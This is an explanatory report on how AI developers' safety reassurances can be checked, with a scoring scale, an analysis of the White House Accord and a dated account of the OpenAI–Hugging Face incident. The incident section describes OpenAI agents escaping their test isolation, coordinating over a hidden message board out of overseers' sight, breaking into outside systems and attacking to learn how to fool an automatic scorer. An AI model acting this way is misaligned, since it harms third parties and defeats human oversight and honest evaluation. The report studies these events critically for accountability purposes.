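# How AI Developers Reassure Governments, Customers and the Public About Safety, and How to Check What They Say

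## Who developers reassure, and why outsiders struggle to check

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. They also produce much of what the public knows about how dangerous those models are and how well anyone controls them. After a data leak, a public quarrel between staff and management, or harm caused by a model, lawmakers, regulators, customers and users want to know whether the company has the problem under control, and the company usually tells them that it does. This kind of statement is a reassurance, meant to show an outside audience that a developer's models are safe or safely managed. It can be a blog post, a letter to a senator, a contract clause or a long technical report. Many reassurances are true, but a false one can read the same as a true one.

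### The companies, their documents and their checkers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, but definitions of "near" differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the state of the art. California's transparency law, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), instead covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer has heavier duties under the law if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

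Developers give most of their written reassurance in three kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. The levels of capability that trigger safeguards are called capability thresholds. A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, comes out with a model and reports its safety tests and safeguards. A *risk report* comes out periodically and assesses the overall risk from a developer's models, including those that only its staff use.

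An *external evaluator* is an outside body that tests models or investigates incidents, usually on terms it has agreed with the developer. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models, and it has investigated how AI agents behaved in the OpenAI–Hugging Face hacking incident. An *external auditor* checks a company's conduct against a stated standard and reports whether the company complied. For example, an evaluator might find that a model can help with a cyberattack, and an auditor would then check whether the company responded to that finding as its own framework required. So far, AI has far more evaluation than auditing. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in the full sense they define did not yet exist,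 although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first modest examples.

### Who is listening, and what they can do about it

The same sentence about safety often goes out to several audiences at once, and they need different things from it.

| Audience | What it wants to know | What it can do if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Whether existing law is enough, and whether the company has been straight with them | Hold hearings, demand documents, write new law |
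| Regulators | What happened, and whether the company met a specific legal duty | Require reports, investigate, seek penalties where a statute allows |
| Business customers and partners | Whether the product will leak data, fail in service or leave them liable | Negotiate contract terms, delay a purchase, change supplier |
| Users | Whether their private information is safe and the product could hurt them | Stop using it, complain, sue |
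| Investors and insurers | Whether an accident could wipe out value or bring claims nobody has priced | Withhold money, raise premiums, exclude AI from cover |

Among the audiences in this table, those with the most power over developers are not always the best informed. A legislature can compel testimony but may have nobody on staff who can interpret an evaluation. A large customer can privately ask for evidence that the public never sees, while an individual user can do little except stop using the product. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly described. Businesses that build on the models also face an unsettled legal standard of care, so a court may later find them negligent for relying on the developer's word, even if that looked sensible at the time.

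### What the developer knows and the audience does not

A developer holds the logs of what its models did, the models it has not released, and the results of its own tests, including unfavorable ones. An outsider has only the product on sale and the documents the company chose to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, and about how well various safeguards work.

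Outsiders struggle most to check what developers say about the models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to know, including what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, whether agents typically run without human steering for seconds or for days, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool the company's monitors. Nobody can find this out by testing the public chatbot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with medicine. Drug companies must give the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing, while most duties on AI developers start when they release a model to customers.

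Publication alone has not been closing the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many indicators and added companies. But those changes can't easily explain the cases in which a company stopped publishing information, as the Israeli developer AI21 Labs did with the computing power behind its model. Companies do report many safety tests, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Five of the largest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little reward for a high one.

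A case from 2026 shows how an accurate public statement can leave out important information. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A fuller, private version put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence summarized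 the central estimate fairly, but a legislative aide who read it could not have known how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was about it.

Developers also gain when people believe their safety claims, because this brings them contracts and investment and may head off regulation. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest inside the firm, where the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for an organization that wants to release it, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even honest developers can be wrong about safety, because a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts and developers do not fully understand the systems they build.

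### When a statement carries information

Economists have studied this problem for half a century. In 1973, Michael Spence asked how good job applicants could prove their ability to an employer who cannot observe it directly. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on corporate environmental claims, summarizes the answer: a signal is informative only if low-quality firms find it too expensive to imitate. Endorsing a voluntary framework or publishing a net-zero pledge fails that test and is known as "cheap talk", because any firm can do it for almost nothing.

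In a hypothetical example, ten AI developers look alike from outside, but five are careful and five are careless. Each would gain $10 million in business if customers believed it was careful.

Suppose first that publishing a statement that it takes safety seriously costs a developer $50,000. This is as worthwhile for the careless firms as for the careful ones, so all ten publish one. A customer who reads one of these statements should therefore still put the odds that the firm is careful at five in ten.

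Now suppose each firm can invite an auditor to inspect its records and publish the result, at a cost of $2 million in fees and staff time. A careful firm passes and comes out $8 million ahead. If the auditor catches every careless firm, a careless firm that applies loses $2 million. It could first repair what the auditor would find, but if the repairs cost $12 million, it would end up $4 million down. Careless firms therefore don't apply, and a customer can be sure that a firm that passes is careful.

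The result depends heavily on how often the auditor catches careless firms. If the auditor misses the problems at four careless firms in five, and customers still treat a pass as proof that a firm is careful, a careless firm that applies can expect to gain 0.8 × $10 million − $2 million = $6 million. All five careless firms then apply and on average four pass, so customers see nine passes, five of them from careful firms. A firm that passes now has a 56% chance of being careful, so a pass is barely better evidence than the press statement. With these numbers, the auditor must catch more than 80% of careless firms to make applying unprofitable for them. If failing also costs a firm $8 million in fines and lost customers, catching 45% is enough.

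Spending on reassurance is evidence that a firm is careful only if the same reassurance would cost a careless firm more. A $20 million advertising campaign about safety proves nothing, because it would cost both kinds of firm the same. Brundage and colleagues think careful firms pay more in the AI market, because responsible developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense."

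Cheap talk can still be informative. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reviews game theory research which finds that messages become less informative as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, but that a speaker who expects to deal with the same listener again may tell the truth to build credibility. A developer that will face the same committee next year therefore has some reason to be careful with its words, though how much depends on whether anyone on the committee keeps and compares records of what it says.

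Developers can also make commitments that are hard to abandon. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor could abandon only at a significant loss, if at all, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Many voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law or contract obliges a company to keep, are weak by that standard. Like the promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, they bind a company only to the extent that breaking them would hurt it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models states in a military crisis and finds that a state can make do with a much smaller costly action if it commits beforehand to a rule for when it will take one. If this also holds for companies, a developer would do better to promise before an audit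 begins that it will publish the findings than to decide after seeing them.

### From principles to verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and to be tested against evidence. One of their examples is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which someone could check by comparing the developer's behavior with the protocols. Another, a promise to act in line with society's interests, names no document or specific behavior to check. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions around the aircraft, rather than manufacturers' publicity about safety.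 They recommended ten ways to build something similar for AI, including third-party audits, shared records of incidents and precise measurement of computing power. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Proposals since then have shifted from checking individual claims to auditing whole companies. Miles Brundage, the lead author, left OpenAI and in January 2026 launched AVERI, a nonprofit that, Fortune (2026) reported, wants to stop AI companies from being the judges of their own safety. The audit proposal that Brundage and colleagues published that month sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend some weeks on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out deliberate deception. Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole organization, because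 a company's flagship product can get a clean result while a riskier model is in use inside the company. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that would carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in arguing for more of them.

Charnock and colleagues propose a more modest measure that could come sooner, a standard list of disclosures about internal models, covering their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. METR tried a version of deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's evaluators use their most capable internal models and read non-public information, and gave up any right to approve the final report. Each company could still redact its own information and, until it had approved the use of that information, withdraw without any announcement. METR acknowledged that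 its need for good relations with the companies had shaped these terms.

### What a developer may fairly keep back

Developers can have good reasons for secrecy, so it is not in itself a sign of guilt. Even the 2020 paper acknowledges that they have "justifiable concerns" about commercial secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse. User logs are the best evidence of what a model did in an incident, but they are also full of other people's private conversations. A detailed account of how a company's monitors work would help a regulator, but it would also help an attacker and possibly a misaligned model trying to evade those monitors. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing such vulnerabilities before they are fixed could help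 attackers.

Disclosure can also speed up the race between developers that it is supposed to calm. A company that reveals a large shift of computing power toward automated research may prompt its rivals to do the same. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding evidence in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that it described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be a sound safety reason, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and a reader without the redacted text cannot tell the two motives apart.

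The usual answer is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and the sensitive detail goes to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality. Delaying publication also protects some sensitive information, since a fact about next month's model loses most of its commercial value once the model is out. Tiered disclosure still requires trust, because the public must rely on the expert instead of the company. But the public can easily check whether the company admits that something is missing. SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

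## Splitting a safety statement into claims that can be checked

Most reassurances mix precise sentences with vague ones. A company might give the exact date of an accident, then describe its safeguards as strong and promise to do better. Someone who judges the statement as a whole may trust the vague promise more because the date is exact. It is safer to ask of each sentence what would show it to be false.

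### Five kinds of claim

Suppose that during a test, a developer's model breaks into another company's computers. The developer then publishes this invented statement:

> On May 3, one of our models entered an outside system during a test. Our staff now watch every test of this kind. We will publish a full account by June 30. If a model does this again, we will stop testing it. Safety is at the heart of everything we do.

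Each sentence makes a different kind of claim.

| Claim | Kind | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| A model entered an outside system on May 3 | Fact about the past | Logs that show an earlier intrusion, or several |
| Staff watch every test | Present practice | One test that nobody watched |
| A full account will appear by June 30 | Dated promise | No account on July 1 |
| If it happens again, testing will stop | Conditional promise | A second intrusion, after which testing continues |
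| Safety is at the heart of everything | Aspiration | Nothing |

Evidence about past events already exists, though most of it may be on the developer's servers. In this case, the company that owns the outside system also has logs, so an investigator could compare the two sets. A description of present practice can go out of date without anyone withdrawing it, so it helps to note the date the developer made it.

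For the dated promise, anyone can check on July 1 whether the developer has published the account. But nobody has defined "full", so the developer could publish two paragraphs on June 30 and say it had kept its word.

Checking a conditional promise means finding out whether the condition was met and, if so, whether the company did what it promised. The company itself usually measures the condition, and an outsider may interpret the measurement differently, as METR did with Anthropic's early warning threshold.

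Aspirations can be sincere, and staff may act on them, but on paper they are cheap talk.

### Seven questions for each claim

After sorting the claims, a reader can ask seven questions about each: who made it, who it was made to, when it should come true by, who will judge it, what evidence they will use, what exceptions apply, and what the penalty is if it fails. If the statement doesn't answer one of these questions, the reader can ask the company.

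It can be hard to tell who made a claim. On December 3, 2026, the White House published a statement about a meeting between its AI task force and six AI companies. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the participants "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." This reassures people about the companies' work, but the assessment is the government's and the companies only repeated it. The wording would also be consistent with a threat that is immediate for a few systems, or one that is widespread but several years away.

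### A scale from uncheckable to checkable by anyone

The scale below was created for this report and is not an industry standard. It grades each claim by who could find out if it were false.

| Score | Who could check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, because no finding would contradict the claim | "We take safety seriously" |
| 1 | Only the company, which alone holds the evidence or defines the test | "Our controls meet our internal standards" |
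| 2 | An outsider whom the company chooses to let in | "Staff reviewed every alert in June", if an auditor may read the logs |
| 3 | An outsider whom the company cannot lawfully refuse | The same claim, if a regulator can demand the logs |
| 4 | Anyone | "We will publish the auditor's report by June 30" |

The score measures how well a claim can be checked, not whether it is true or important. A promise is scored on how well it can be checked when it falls due. A promise to publish a blog post on Friday therefore scores 4, while a true and important claim about a company's unreleased models may score 1. A company can also raise its scores by promising less, so readers should note what each claim would establish if it were true.

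### The White House Accord, line by line

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good text to practice on because it is short and its signatories have since added dates to it. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, after a run of accidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

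The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Early reports listed Musk's company as xAI, but the White House later listed it as SpaceX. Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Stan also relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang and administration officials helped shape it, so the companies played a large part in writing their own obligations.

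A wire report in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
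2. **An internal team.** It makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Read literally, these four statements are aspirations rather than promises and score 0, because the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. A company that did none of the four things could still truthfully say it believes every company should do them. Connor Martin points out this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin used to negotiate safeguards with companies as deputy director of CFIUS,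 the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and he writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words as unfalsifiable.

Martin found the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise, without giving dates, to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This promise scores 1 because only the companies would know whether they had met, and "regularly" could mean every month or every other year.

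A more generous reading is that the companies have bound themselves to the measures, since the document describes itself as a "Joint Commitment" and Mascellino reports that they committed to the measures whether or not they later become law. On that reading, the controls and the internal team would score 2, because the outside auditor could inspect them. But the September text had no dates, so a company without an auditor could always say it was about to hire one. News coverage did not settle which reading is right. Free Press Journal wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers, while Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, wrote that it "urges" developers to adopt them. Anyone who has to rely on a pledge should read the original, which in this case fits on a page.

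The companies addressed the public and their customers, but gave neither any right to see evidence. The text provides for only two judges, the auditor and the company's own board committee. It lists no exceptions, although the word "should" allows for them. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that a company that ignored the agreement would face no stated consequences. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing".

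The nearest thing to an enforcer came two weeks later, when a federal task force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on topics including control of models and accountability for them. It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The seven questions can be applied to government statements too, and this warning does badly on them because it doesn't specify a deadline or a penalty.

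### The December dates

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a "nonbinding accord". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) breaks the White House statement into five commitments, which score very differently.

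| Each company's commitment | Due | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | 2 | The auditor could confirm that the team exists and does its job |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | 4 if the company names the auditor, otherwise 1 | A named auditor can confirm or deny it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | 4 | Anyone can see whether the announcement appears |
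| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | 1 | The company decides what counts as the minimum |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | January 31, 2027 | 0 | A company whose committee never meets can say that it aimed to |

This is a clear improvement on September. On January 1, a reporter can ask all six companies who their auditor is and where their roadmap is, and compare the answers. If a company declines to name its auditor, that will be a reason for doubt, even if it has hired one.

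But both commitments that can score 4 concern events that are weak evidence of safety. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work or for anyone to publish what they find. A company could hire an auditor on December 30 to examine a single control. If the auditor reports in April that the control doesn't work and the company files the report away, the company has still fully kept its promise to hire an auditor.

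The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work. In the December statement, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the controls, testing the models or only receiving regular reports. The September wording allowed an "auditor or evaluator", so a company that already paid someone to test its models might have counted that as compliance. The December wording drops the evaluator but doesn't define "auditor", so a company could still call the same contractor an auditor. Neither version includes criteria for the auditor's independence, which depends on who pays, who sets the scope and who controls the report.

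Three faults in the December wording turn up in many other safety statements:

- **"Aim to."** This turns a promise about an event into a promise about an intention. Nobody outside the company can observe an intention, and the company can always claim to have had it. "Try to", "work toward" and "intend to" do the same.
- **An undefined "minimum".** The word suggests a floor below which no company may fall, but here it has no content. A minimum such as "no model runs with internet access unless a monitor can cut it off" would give an auditor something to test. As things stand, a single page of generalities would do. "Robust" has the same defect in the September text.
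- **Standards that the company sets for itself.** A clean audit against a company's own rules shows only that it followed them, and the easiest way to pass is to write easy rules. The timetable makes this worse, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply.

A company that wanted a higher score could write, for example: "By December 31 we will name our external auditor. By January 31 we will publish the standard it will use. By June 30 we will publish its findings in full, marking anything we remove and explaining why." Each sentence scores 4. The company takes a risk by committing to publish the findings before it knows what they are, but that commitment is also what would make the promise useful to a reader.

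### For and against pledges like this one

The best argument for the Accord is speed. By Stan's account, the idea came out of a state dinner in the week before the signing, and the first dates fell about nine weeks after the signing. Legislation on a contested subject rarely moves that quickly, and the accidents that prompted the Accord were already happening. Administration officials also prefer this approach on principle. At the Accord's launch, the vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

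A pledge can also make a later law easier to write and pass. The text says that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense, and The News International notes that state and federal drafts already include internal controls and outside audits. If the six companies spend 2027 working with auditors, lawmakers can learn what an audit costs and what it misses before they require one, and the companies will find it harder to argue that audits are impossible. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, also called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

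However, Basu reports that one of the signatories' allies, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu interprets this as a claim that the work was already done, rather than just beginning. People can therefore use the same statement as a first draft of a law or as a reason not to pass one.

Martin's main objection is that the Accord does not change the companies' incentives. A company will move money and computing power from capability to safety only if safety work pays at least as well as building a better model, or if safety failures become expensive enough to justify the move. According to figures Martin cites from Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, the company had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position is under great pressure to sell better models, and a pledge without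 a penalty does little to offset that pressure. The agreements that Martin's former committee makes with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin sees promising ideas in the Accord but concludes that it leaves others to create those conditions.

The pledge may also have changed little in practice. Deutscher observes that the companies had already adopted several of the measures, and that these don't always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. OpenAI could truthfully have said before the accident that it had internal controls, but outsiders would have needed an audit with a published result to know how well those controls worked.

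Audits could also be unreliable if companies choose lenient auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors too, because a credible market protects those who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." The worry is sound, although the auditor would gain from such rules. If any firm can call itself an AI auditor, a company under deadline has reason to pick the cheapest and least demanding one.

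Martin wrote two months before the December dates, which address part of the criticism. From January 1, outsiders will be able to verify some of the promises, but they will still be unable to enforce them. The promises that would reveal most about safety, which are the standards and the board's review of compliance, have the lowest scores.

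## The first public statement after an incident

After an accident, a company usually has to speak before it understands what happened. Its first *incident disclosure*, meaning its public or official account of a safety or security failure, is based on less evidence than any later one. Evidence that contradicts it may take weeks to come out, and by then reporters have repeated the first version.

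### What the company has to decide

An early statement lets other people protect themselves. Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, days after a break-in, and advised users to replace their access tokens. That advice would have been much less useful a month later. An early statement also lets the company describe the incident before others do, which public relations researchers call "stealing thunder". However, early statements are more likely to be wrong than later ones.

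Detail makes a statement useful to other developers and lets outsiders check it. A company may have to leave out a victim's name, a working password or an unfixed flaw. It has less excuse for leaving out dates, which rarely help an attacker but let readers work out how long a problem went unnoticed.

When a company says who discovered the problem, it is also making a claim about safety. Its own monitors work at least some of the time if they caught the accident, but they may not work if the victim had to report it. A company whose staff found the problem has good reason to credit them, provided it says what they found and when.

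Publishing a provisional cause helps other developers know what to look for in their own systems. The cause is also the part of the statement most likely to change, because investigators can count the affected servers in days but may need weeks to read everything the models wrote. The company also has a stake in which cause is named, because a wrong setting is easier to fix, and to explain to customers, than a model willing to attack strangers.

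When the first statement turns out to be wrong, the company can rewrite it, which hides the error, or add dated updates above it, which preserves the record but leaves the wrong sentence uncorrected. A better option is to mark the sentence itself, with the date and the reason for the change.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident by date

In July 2026, OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's systems without authorization while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

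Hugging Face made the first public statement, and separated what it had established from what it had not. It had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and it didn't know which AI model was behind the attack. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The statement is a good template, although candor was easier for Hugging Face because it was the victim, and it used the occasion to recommend open models, which are its business.

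OpenAI (2026) published its first post on July 21, one day after its staff had connected their models to the break-in. The company named itself as the source, called its findings preliminary and promised more. It did not say when the attack happened or when anyone at OpenAI noticed. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). By July 25 Reuters had reported that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed, as cited in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026).

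In updates on July 28 and 29, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other services, and that it had asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to assess the models' behavior. By then Hugging Face had published a detailed technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dated July 27. OpenAI's full technical report, published on August 26, described a much longer history than the July posts had suggested.

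| Date | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| July 5 | Staff open a security incident after agents take control of an internal service | |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | |
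| July 11–13 | Models break into Hugging Face and OpenAI does not notice | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| July 19 | An alert goes off about other activity, in OpenAI's own network | |
| July 20 | Staff connect OpenAI's models to the break-in | |
| July 21 | | OpenAI's first post |
| July 25 | | Press reports of late detection |
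| July 28–29 | | OpenAI's updates |
| August 26 | | OpenAI's full report, and a separate one by METR and Redwood |

### Early wording and later findings

The most misleading sentence in the July 21 post is "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." It follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face, so most readers would conclude that OpenAI had caught that attack. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* repeated the claim the next day. By OpenAI's own later account, the July 19 alert concerned separate activity that played no part in the break-in, and Hugging Face had already detected and contained the attack. In context, the sentence was false, and OpenAI had the facts that contradict it when it published the post. OpenAI's staff do deserve credit for following the alert to a set of Hugging Face credentials, contacting the company,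 and establishing within about a day that their own models were probably responsible for the attack.

The phrase "highly isolated environment" at best described the design. OpenAI explained in the same post that the models had got out, so it was not hiding the failure. But by July 21 the isolation had failed several times. Agents had reached the internet in late May, taken over an internal service in late June and reached the internet again on July 8. On July 28 OpenAI narrowed the claim, writing that the test gave models no "direct" internet access, which was accurate. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that this restriction had been insufficient, but in one heading it still described the tests as taking place "in a secure environment".

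OpenAI's first post also left out the sighting in May, the alert in June, the security incident of July 5 and the message board. In the first hours of July 20, responders had already shut down 311 storage areas that agents used for messages, but OpenAI staff first described the board in public at a security conference on August 5, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI may not have left these facts out deliberately. It reports that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board, even though on-call staff had traced it a week earlier. If warnings didn't reach the people who ran the response, they may not have reached the people who wrote the post either. That would be an innocent explanation, but not a reassuring one about how the company manages safety.

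Nobody could yet have known the scale or motive of the attack on July 21. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, figures that nobody could have produced in a day. OpenAI first said that the models wanted the answers to the test, a "rather narrow testing goal." METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the August report, adds that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access for the group. OpenAI can't be blamed for not knowing this in July, but it should not have introduced its theory with the words "All evidence suggests" when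 it had barely begun to read the evidence.

With what its records held on July 21, OpenAI could have published something like this invented statement:

> On July 20 we found evidence that our models carried out the intrusion Hugging Face disclosed on July 16. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. We did not notice it while it was happening. On July 5 we opened a security incident involving the same test, and we are checking whether the two are connected. We do not yet know why the models did this.

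This version is shorter than the original and would have needed no correction. A lawyer might still have objected to the third and fourth sentences, since a plaintiff could quote them in court. OpenAI had outside counsel on its response team, and fear of liability is a real reason for saying less. But saying less meant that the public learned about the late detection from Reuters instead of from OpenAI.

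OpenAI dated its updates but never marked the original errors. After August 26, it put a link to its findings at the top of the July 21 page but left the sentence about its own security team unchanged below. OpenAI also admitted a failure in only one of its two August documents. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they "should have".

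Later reporting added to the August account too. On September 16, CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported researchers' findings that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and searched the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI's report had already described agents using exposed user tokens that month, but its account of May doesn't mention a search for vulnerabilities in the site. Two weeks later, according to Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the New York Times reported that staff had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in.

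### Openness or publicity

Some of those closest to the incident praised OpenAI's openness. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration in a quotation at the end of OpenAI's first post. METR called OpenAI's sharing of about 1,300 agent transcripts, with the models' raw reasoning, "an excellent precedent". Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing. All three had some reason to be polite, because Hugging Face was still investigating alongside OpenAI, METR depends on developers for access, and Anthropic was disclosing its own incidents in the post that commended OpenAI. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue also asked for the details of the hack to be released so that the industry could study them.

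Others wanted much more information quickly. In Forlini's July article, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. Redwood's chief scientist posted 13 points for OpenAI to investigate, and within days OpenAI announced Redwood's role in the assessment.

The wording of the disclosure gives some support to the suspicion that it was partly publicity. In the headline, OpenAI said that it and Hugging Face "partner to address" an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In the post, OpenAI stressed the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, wrote that OpenAI had framed the disclosure as a transparency exercise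 and that the real timeline was "considerably less flattering."

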